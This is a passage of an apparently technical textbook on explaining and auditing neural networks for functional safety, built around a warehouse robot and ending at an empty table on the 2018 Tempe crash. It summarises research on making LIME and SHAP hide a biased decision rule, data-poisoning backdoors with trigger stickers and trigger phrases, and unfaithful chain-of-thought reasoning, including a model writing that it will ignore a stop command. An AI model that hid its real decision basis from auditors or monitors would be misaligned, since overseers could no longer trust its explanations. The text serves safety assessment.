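A saliency map is a picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much that pixel matters to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for "person near" and x is the image. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when each pixel value changes slightly. For the simple detector with the score a × vest + b × outline, the gradient is (a, b), the two weights an engineer would want to know.

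Gradients can be misleading when the score is not linear. Suppose the score is vest + outline but cannot exceed 1. For a person with both features the sum is 2, so a small change in either leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are zero. The integrated gradients method starts from a blank image, increases all features together and averages the gradient along the way. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature receives a share of 0.5, and the shares add up to the score.

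Perturbation-based methods never look inside the network. Software alters or hides parts of the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, as choosing a linear model g that minimises

sum over altered inputs x′ of [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · π(x′), plus Ω(g)

Here f is the network, π gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory so that the features' contributions add up to the difference between this output and an average output.

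For example, suppose a detector scores 0.9 for a person in a vest, 0.8 if the software hides everything except the vest, 0.2 if it hides only the vest, and 0 if it hides both the vest and the person's outline. Adding the vest raises the score by 0.8 without the outline and by 0.7 with it, so the vest's average share is 0.75. The outline's share, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The detector therefore relies mainly on the vest. But to obtain these numbers, the software had to query the network with images that no camera would record, such as a vest floating in an empty aisle.

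### Maps that barely depend on the network

An explanation of a network should change if the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed even after all the learned parameters had been replaced. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signed values almost immediately stopped correlating with the original map.

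In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any network. A map that outlines a person can therefore look convincing even when the network cannot recognise people.

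Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, and the tests have weaknesses. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome depends partly on how testers randomise the parameters. Random parameters may also make gradients noisier, so a map could change for reasons unrelated to what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to the warehouse robot's.

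### Explanations as evidence for an assessor

An assessor has to consider that a developer may want the explanation to look good. To show how a developer could achieve this, Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants to build classifiers that decided purely by race or gender. They then trained a second model to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The combined system applied the biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones.

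When one harmless feature served as the decoy, LIME ranked it first for all test records in two of the datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP ranked it first for 100%, 84% and 85% of test records. The combined system still agreed with the original biased rule on all real records in the LIME version, but on only 75% to 91% of them in the SHAP version.

Few developers of safety functions would build such a system, but the experiment also matters for honest developers. LIME and SHAP measure behaviour on altered inputs, and a network may not treat a person with a grey patch over the vest like a person in a grey coat. An assessor who suspects that a network relies on vests can ask for photographs of people without vests.

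The choice of examples is another problem. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Such a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. A developer who presents only the map for the correct class hides this limitation. Assessors could reasonably also demand maps for wrong classes and for a randomised network, on images they choose themselves.

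### Finding faults in development

Experiments best support using explanations to find a wrong cue that engineers already suspect. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds without animals, the network still classified 97% of them correctly. Maps from the explanation methods highlighted the background. The same methods were poor at exposing wrong labels. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the maps for mislabelled images closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct labels.

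The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale. Depending on the kind of map, median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the latter highlighted the wrong part of the image but did not firmly reject the model. They rejected the model with wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

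Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later examined cues that nobody had mentioned to the tester, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers. Some participants were warned about possible false cues. The table gives median recommendations on the same 1-to-5 scale.

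| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dependence on named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines. Only participants who had both TCAV and the warning clearly rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same.

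Maps can also falsely suggest that a network relies on the hospital tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the task and method, and between 0.41 and 0.81 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network on images with and without the tag, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

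### Operators and wrong advice

If the warehouse robot fails to brake, it and the approaching person close a 5-metre gap in 1.4 seconds, so no operator could read a heat map in time. Explanations could help only with slower decisions. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an automated car drives very carefully because of black ice, and the driver takes control because they do not understand why. A short message about the ice might prevent the driver from taking over.

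Medical studies have tested more directly whether explanations help people catch errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The researchers then added predictions from an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, with or without an image-based explanation.

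| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the estimated benefit of the explanation was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the 11.3 points lost. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand the explanation itself as well as what it communicates.

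Results for specialists are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added to the predictions. The gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved reasoning problems with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation.

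One reason may be that explanations make people rely on AI more without making them more selective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased average reliance but not accuracy. Another possible reason is information overload. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Seeing the coefficients of a model with two features helped people predict its output. But people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage practically disappeared when the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual. An alert that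 the current scene is unusual may therefore help an operator more than an explanation of the calculation.

Explanations help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly affected their judgement of whether a text was positive or negative. In the positive-or-negative task, the explanations contained little that people could not already see. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content with AI assistance. AI errors reduced their accuracy less when the assistance used a format called Evaluative AI, but people took longer to decide than with conventional explanations.

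Another option is to keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice and explanations with collecting the human and AI judgements independently and then combining them. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to AI advice, while the independent procedure improved accuracy by 3 percentage points. This is because an operator who has seen the network's answer and a persuasive explanation for it is no longer an independent check. The operator and the network may then fail on the same case, as redundant channels can when they are not independent.

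### Explanations in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a complete explanation, but researchers call it faithful only if it states the factors that determined the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to consistency, the average was 35.5%.

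The figures depend on the test and the scoring method. In earlier work that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% with its own cues, and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

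*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, which contain no artificially planted hints. Further training does not necessarily improve faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a result in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

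Other researchers argue that written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a model writes that it will ignore a stop command, a monitor can act on that sentence, but it should not treat the absence of such a sentence as evidence that the model will obey.

### Reconstructing an accident

After an accident, investigators need to find the cause of one output, which is a narrower task than explaining the network's general behavior. If the robot recorded the camera frame and investigators can reproduce the calculation exactly, they can change one thing at a time in that frame. Suppose the output was "clear" when a person was standing in the shadow of a rack. If it changes to "person near" when investigators brighten the shadow, but stays the same when they change other parts of the image, the shadow contributed to the miss.

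This test runs the real network, so it avoids the errors of a simplified model such as LIME's. But it uses an altered image, so investigators should confirm the result with a lamp and a volunteer in the aisle. They must also find out how many other shadows have the same effect, because the purpose is to remove a systematic failure, not just to explain one collision. The Bureau of Indian Standards text endorses explanations for such inquiries if someone has recorded the input data. If the robot used a language model, the model's written reasoning would give investigators a lead but could not establish the cause.

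### Features inside the network

Some researchers try to explain a network's intermediate calculations. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the values in one layer as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two settings, four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent features. A safety engineer would be at least as interested in the rare ones, such as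 a feature for people in wheelchairs.

The researchers then fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and applied it to a real language model. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained versions scored 0.90 and 0.72. As with saliency maps eight years earlier, the explanations were plausible even though the methods had learned much less than they appeared to. Trained autoencoders may still find something real, but the result shows that the usual scores cannot confirm it.

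### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can understand directly. If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, so one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the remaining 10%. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

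One reply is that no such interpretable model exists for perception. The brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a person's age or number of offences, so a readable rule list over pixels is of little use. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but holds that designers can build some forms of it into vision networks without losing accuracy. Under Rudin's proposal, a camera network would still be allowed wherever no interpretable model performs as well.

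Others consider tested performance more important than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments such as aspirin without knowing how they work, because experience and trials showed that they worked. This argument is persuasive when trials can measure the relevant failure rate, but they cannot measure a rate as low as the robot's target of one dangerous failure per million hours. Safety engineers have traditionally relied on inspecting the design in such cases, so opacity is a more serious problem in functional safety than in most of medicine.

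The experiment with apartment prices gives reason not to assume that a readable model makes people better at catching errors. But its participants were laypeople making quick estimates, and engineers with weeks to review a model may do better. For the robot, the most practical compromise is the TR 5469 design that keeps the distance limit in written code, so the decision rule is fully readable and only the perception is opaque.

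### What the standards expect

According to TR 5469, if AI became sufficiently explainable, developers could understand how it decides and assure its safety in much the same way as under current standards. They might also extract the knowledge from a model and rewrite it as ordinary software. But TR 5469 considers it impractical at present to require sufficient explanations for every Class II system. It recommends partial techniques such as heat maps as an aid to verification and audits, and suggests checking whether explanations are correct, complete, reproducible and understandable to the people who need them.

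They also reject a tempting shortcut. An explanation of a network's middle layers cannot by itself justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. Suppose engineers find a unit in the middle of a pedestrian detector that equals 1 whenever a person is present and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for pavement. The last layer calculates

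score = 0.4 × person + 0.4 × pavement − 0.5

and the detector reports a person if the score is positive. The explanation of the "person" unit is entirely correct. Yet a person scores 0.3 if there is pavement in the image and −0.1 if there is none, so the detector misses anyone who crosses the road where the camera sees no pavement.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, treats explainability more generally. It describes methods according to what groups such as developers, users and regulators want from an explanation, and covers their use across an AI system's life cycle. This helps a safety team state whom an explanation is for and when it is needed. The specification is not a functional safety standard, so the team must still decide how faithful an explanation has to be before a safety claim can depend on it.

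### A detector that relies on the pavement

Explanations are more useful for challenging a safety claim than for proving one. Suppose the pavement detector's developers claim that it detects pedestrians wherever they are. In their 1,000 test images, 980 people are on the pavement and 20 are in the road. Some pavement is visible in 14 of the 20 road images, so the detector misses only the other 6 people. The overall detection rate is 99.4%. Because nobody recorded where the people stood, nobody notices that the detector missed 30% of those in the road. Images of empty pavement score −0.1, which is too low to cause false alarms that would reveal the problem.

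An engineer then looks at saliency maps and sees paving slabs highlighted beside the pedestrians. This could be a false alarm, like the highlighted hospital tags in networks that ignored them. So the engineer has 100 people cross a closed road in front of the camera, and the detector misses 31 of them. This disproves the claim whether or not the saliency map described the network accurately, because the engineer used the map only to choose which 100 encounters to test.

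If the maps had highlighted only the people, the developers could not have concluded that the detector was safe. The maps might have traced outlines regardless of what the network had learned, and they would have covered only the images someone chose to examine. New maps made after the team adds pictures of people in the road and retrains the network would have the same limits. If they no longer highlighted paving slabs, that would be consistent with a successful repair, but the evidence for it would have to come from another set of crossings. Even then, the network might rely on some other regularity in the training images that nobody has thought to look for.

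## Experiments and audits on training data

The team in the last example tried to repair its pavement detector by adding pictures of people in the road. The team had no faulty line of code to correct, because the training data and the loss function take the place of a written specification. An error in the data therefore resembles an error in the requirements, and a safety case needs evidence about the dataset as well as the trained network.

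### Data as a specification

The rules that labellers follow are part of this specification. If the rules don't cover images that show only an arm sticking out from behind a rack, one labeller may label them "person near" and another "clear". The dataset then contains conflicting requirements, and the network's response to arms may depend on how many of these images each labeller received. A reviewer can look for such conflicts by giving the same few hundred images to several labellers and comparing their answers.

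Even a dataset without conflicts shows only what the developers wanted. Showing that the robot detects crouching people requires tests of the trained network.

### Four criteria for a dataset

The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets out four criteria for training and test data, all tied to the hazard analysis. The table applies them to the warehouse robot.

| Criterion | Example for the robot | Possible check |
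|---|---|---|
| Every safety-relevant scenario has data | A person crouching behind a pallet, a person stepping out between racks | Count the images for each entry in the hazard analysis |
| The test data cover all reasonable variations of each scenario | Crouching people by day and night, with and without vests | Count combinations of attributes |
| The data for each situation are numerous and diverse enough | Many people on many nights, not one colleague photographed 500 times | Count people, days and cameras |
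| Results are stable across inputs that a person would group together | The same crouching person in slightly different light | Vary the images and compare the outputs |

The first criterion depends on a complete hazard analysis. If the analysis omits scooters, a dataset without them passes. The third is impossible to meet as written, because it requires "complete coverage of the possible states" of the trained system, and nobody knows how to list those states for a network with millions of parameters. A more practical suggestion in the same clause is to derive the amount of test data from the intended probability of failure. A claim of less than one miss in a thousand requires about 3,000 failure-free encounters for each situation that needs its own claim.

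The fourth criterion is independence between training and test data. If the team splits a video at random, frames of one person's walk end up in both sets, and the network can pass the test by recognising the scene. Splitting by person and by day avoids this.

### Covering combinations

The number of variations soon becomes too large to check. If the team describes each encounter by ten attributes, such as clothing, posture, lighting and distance, with four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one staged encounter a minute, the team would need about two years without a break to try each combination once.

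Pairwise coverage needs far fewer cases. Every pair of values, such as "crouching" and "dark coat", must occur together in at least one case. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. One case covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least 16 cases. *Profiles of covering arrays of strength two* (Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez, 2013) gives a table of 26 cases that covers every pair of values for 15 attributes with four values each. Deleting five columns leaves a valid table for ten attributes, so 26 cases are enough.

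Those 26 cases can cover at most 3,120 of the 7,680 possible combinations of three values, or 41%. Suppose the network misses people only when they are crouching, wearing a dark coat and in poor light. The table includes a case for every pair of these conditions but may have none with all three, so the network could pass every test.

Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software and assumes, according to *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve few factors. *Combinatorial software testing* supports this with the example of a web server in which one or two values were enough to trigger about 70% of failures, and three or fewer triggered almost 90%. Results are mixed even for conventional programs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found that random tests were better than an equal number of pairwise tests at finding deadlocks in a network simulator.

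*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 1,500 questions about photographs, disturbing the image and the question's text at the same time. It combined five kinds of image disturbance with five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. Two models from the open-weight Qwen family answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly in their original form and under each disturbance alone. The models failed on 29% and 26% of these questions under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations led to a failure.

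Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method exposed.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise coverage | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise coverage did better than random choice but still missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions. Chance variation explains little of this, because about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests. The last row suggests that the robot's team could improve its testing with little effort by recording which combinations made earlier networks fail and testing those first. However, the models had to answer questions in words, so the percentages themselves may not apply to a person detector.

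The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends pairwise coverage for medium safety requirements. For high requirements, developers choose pairs, triples or larger combinations for each risk according to its severity. If developers cannot obtain enough training data for a case, the text lets them loosen the coverage standard, provided they record this and test the case separately in the whole system.

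### How much a large dataset covers

Aviation guidance is stricter, as EASA expects test data to cover the whole operating domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as covering every relevant combination of parameter values. Their example is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They divide relative altitude into 100 steps, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. Their earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million records, but these covered only 3.36% of the combinations (about 6,450), with an average of about 300 records per covered combination.

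Some empty combinations don't matter, because the aircraft cannot reach them or are in no danger there. Removing these reduced the space by about 60%, and the method then lists the remaining gaps so that engineers can simulate them. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A combination counts as covered if it contains a single record, even though it spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second.

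Training data can also be compared with recordings from service. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure of the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If a month of warehouse recordings contains 600 different pairs of attribute values and 30 of them never occur in the training data, the measure is 0.05. The list of those 30 pairs is more useful than the number because the team can use it to decide which images to collect. The comparison works only for attributes that someone has recorded.

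### What audits of driving data have found

The car supplier Bosch has applied pairwise analysis to public driving datasets. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, recorded which of 34 labelled classes, such as cars, bridges and riders, appeared in each image of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. For pairs of classes, the training images contained 89.8% of the possible combinations of presence and absence, and the validation images 82.9%. No validation image showed a tunnel, so that set cannot test how a network handles tunnels. Some other gaps are harmless, such as those that arise because the recording car's own bonnet is labelled the same way in every image. A larger dataset contained 96.4% of the combinations.

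Collecting more data at random closes such gaps slowly. In a model of a road crossing with ten attributes, Gladisch and colleagues covered all 321 permitted pairs of attribute values with 21 planned cases. Twenty-one random cases missed about 28 pairs, 50 missed about three, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two.

An audit of this kind cannot reveal missing groups of people, because Cityscapes puts all pedestrians into a single class, "person". Counting children or wheelchair users requires additional labels. Xinyue Li and colleagues added labels for age, gender and skin tone in a 2023 study of eight pedestrian detectors. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A shortage of children in the training data could explain this, but so could their smaller size in the image. Comparing children with more distant adults who appear the same height would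 help separate the two explanations. The warehouse robot's safety claim fails for children in either case, but a data shortage might call for more images of children, while a size problem might call for a sharper camera.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Coverage counts rely on labels, and labels are often wrong even in datasets that thousands of researchers use. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's confident predictions, and in most of the datasets five people then reviewed each flagged item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

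The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. Experts also examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images and found problems in 16% of them, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of the problem images in that sample fit two of the classes, so the 20% figure includes many labels that are incomplete rather than false.

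Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal results from the scoring, because an answer that matches the wrong label cannot also match the right one. But the large networks matched the wrong labels more often, possibly because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

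The same effect could make the robot's team choose the wrong network. Suppose labellers overlook a person crouching in shadow in 10 of 10,000 test images and label those images "clear". A network that also misses all ten people is scored as correct on those images. A better network that detects them is scored as having ten false alarms, and the team may even retrain it to remove them. Checking labels only where a network disagrees with them would expose the errors when testing the better network, but not when testing the one that makes the same mistakes. The team could have a second group independently label every "clear" image, or use staged encounters in which the testers know a person is present because they placed them there.

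### Robustness and the choice of training data

The composition of a dataset also affects how well a network performs in conditions the dataset does not cover. Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For most image networks, accuracy on shifted test sets rises roughly linearly with accuracy on ordinary ones. CLIP was much more accurate on the shifted sets than this trend predicts. It differed from earlier networks in several ways, so this result alone did not establish which difference was responsible.

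Fang and colleagues tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match images with their captions. Switching from ImageNet photographs to YFCC, a broader collection from the photo website Flickr, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that robustness depends mainly on the choice of training images and that other factors have little or no effect.

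*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) argues that comparisons of model robustness are misleading unless they control for the training data, but treats the exact source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. In its experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP version of ResNet-50 trained on 400 million, so a well-chosen small dataset can produce about as much robustness as a far larger one.

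For the robot, these results favour 10,000 images from each of ten warehouses over 100,000 from one. The team cannot use them to work out how many warehouses are enough, because neither paper provides a way to predict a network's error rate at a new site by measuring a dataset. The safety case can use the variety of the training data to explain why the network should work elsewhere, but the team needs tests at other sites to show that it does.

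### Synthetic images for rare cases

Some gaps are hard to fill with photographs because the situation is rare or staging it would endanger someone. The Bureau of Indian Standards text accepts simulation as a source of test data when real data lack diversity. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, proposes a cycle in which engineers test a driving network against each part of its operating domain, generate images for the parts where it performs poorly, retrain it and test again. The paper describes a concept, so evidence that synthetic images help has to come from other experiments.

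In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), Sara Beery and colleagues treated deer as a rare species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and added computer-generated deer to the training data. Errors on real deer fell considerably, and varied scenes helped most. In 2018, Jonathan Tremblay and colleagues trained car detectors on deliberately unrealistic images with random textures and lighting. After further training on real photographs, these detectors performed better than detectors trained only on real photographs.

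The difference between generated and real images, called the domain gap, also creates a risk. If every wheelchair user in the robot's training data is computer-generated and every empty aisle is a photograph, the network could learn that a computer-generated look means "person near" and then miss a real wheelchair user. Adding generated images of empty aisles would remove that cue. Testing on more generated images would not reveal the mistake, so the team still needs encounters with real wheelchairs, though far fewer than training would require.

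More training data, real or synthetic, helps only when the network is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty in the image itself. If an aisle is so dark that a person leaves no trace in the camera's pixels, a million synthetic images of dark aisles won't help, and the warehouse needs a lamp or a laser scanner.

### Deliberately corrupted data

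Gaps and wrong labels usually arise by accident, but an attacker can also insert harmful examples, which is called data poisoning. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this for road signs in 2017. They added training images of stop signs with a small sticker and labelled them as speed limit signs. The network recognised signs without the sticker normally but classified most stop signs with it as speed limit signs. An ordinary test set contains no such stickers, so high accuracy on it is no evidence against a hidden trigger.

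In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For language models, this contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the number for an image network could be quite different. But the result undermines the argument that a few bad examples must be harmless because the dataset is huge.

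The robot's team can defend itself mainly by controlling where data come from. The fourth criterion in the Bureau of Indian Standards text includes reviewing the credibility of data sources and collection. Images from the company's own cameras, with a record of everyone who changed a label, are easier to justify in a safety case than images from the web. The same records also help with accidental errors, such as when a labeller misunderstands the instructions for a week.

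### Data quality standards

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its first four parts, published in 2024, deal with terminology, quality measures, requirements for managing data quality and a process framework. A fifth part, on governance, followed in 2025. The quality measures include accuracy and completeness, as well as balance, diversity and representativeness, which matter especially for machine learning. A team can use these measures to define what it means by a "representative" dataset and to report the result in a form that an assessor can check. The series is not specific to functional safety, so the team has to derive the required values from its own hazard analysis.

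In the dataset life cycle of ISO/PAS 8800, such values become dataset requirements. If the analysis finds that the robot's data lack wheelchair users, a requirement could be to collect images of 50 different wheelchair users in every aisle and on every shift. Verification checks whether the collected images meet that requirement, while validation must establish whether the requirement was right, for example by checking whether the images include the electric wheelchairs that visitors bring.

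### What retraining does to old evidence

The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the interference between data added for different hazards "non-separability". A detector with a single parameter can show how it happens. Suppose the detector reports a person whenever an object is taller than a threshold, and training places the threshold halfway between the tallest object labelled "clear" and the shortest labelled "person near". In the data, the tallest "clear" object is a box 0.6 metres high and the shortest person is 1.5 metres tall, so the threshold is 1.05 metres. The detector also detects a crouching person 1.1 metres tall, although the data contain no one crouching.

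The robot then keeps stopping for cartons 1.2 metres high, so the team adds images of them labelled "clear", which raises the threshold to 1.35 metres. The unnecessary stops end, but the detector now misses the crouching person. Every new label was correct, and a test with only cartons and standing people would show an improvement.

A negative flip is a case that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Sijie Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 reduced the total number of errors, but about 4% of all test images changed from right to wrong. That update changed the architecture and not the data. Even a new random seed can change individual answers, as the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues showed with 50 equally accurate copies of ResNet-50.

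As with disturbed images, a better overall result can hide new misses, which can be more dangerous than old ones. Workers may have learned to keep away from the robot beside a certain rack because it does not react to them there, but they would not expect it to miss them in a place where it has always stopped.

Old test results therefore do not apply to the new network, but the team can largely reuse the test images and their labels. It can run every stored encounter through both networks and list the people whom only the new one misses. The team also needs to recheck the dataset's coverage. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that adding data to correct one imbalance changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier check of completeness.

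A stored encounter also stops being an independent test once the team has studied the missed person and added similar images to the training data. It remains useful for detecting regressions, but a claim about the failure rate needs encounters that played no part in development. Suppose the team reserves 2,995 such encounters, enough to reject a network with a failure probability of 0.001 in 95% of cases. If it tests five successive networks of that quality on them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, the team needs either fresh encounters for each version or a stricter test planned for all five.

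## Accident investigations and records from deployed systems

A system in service encounters situations its developers did not choose. Investigators can reconstruct individual accidents, and regulators can count crashes over millions of miles. Most public records concern road vehicles, partly because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since 2021 required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

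### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot enforce safety rules. The table shows how the system classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 20 metres per second (45 mph).

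| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
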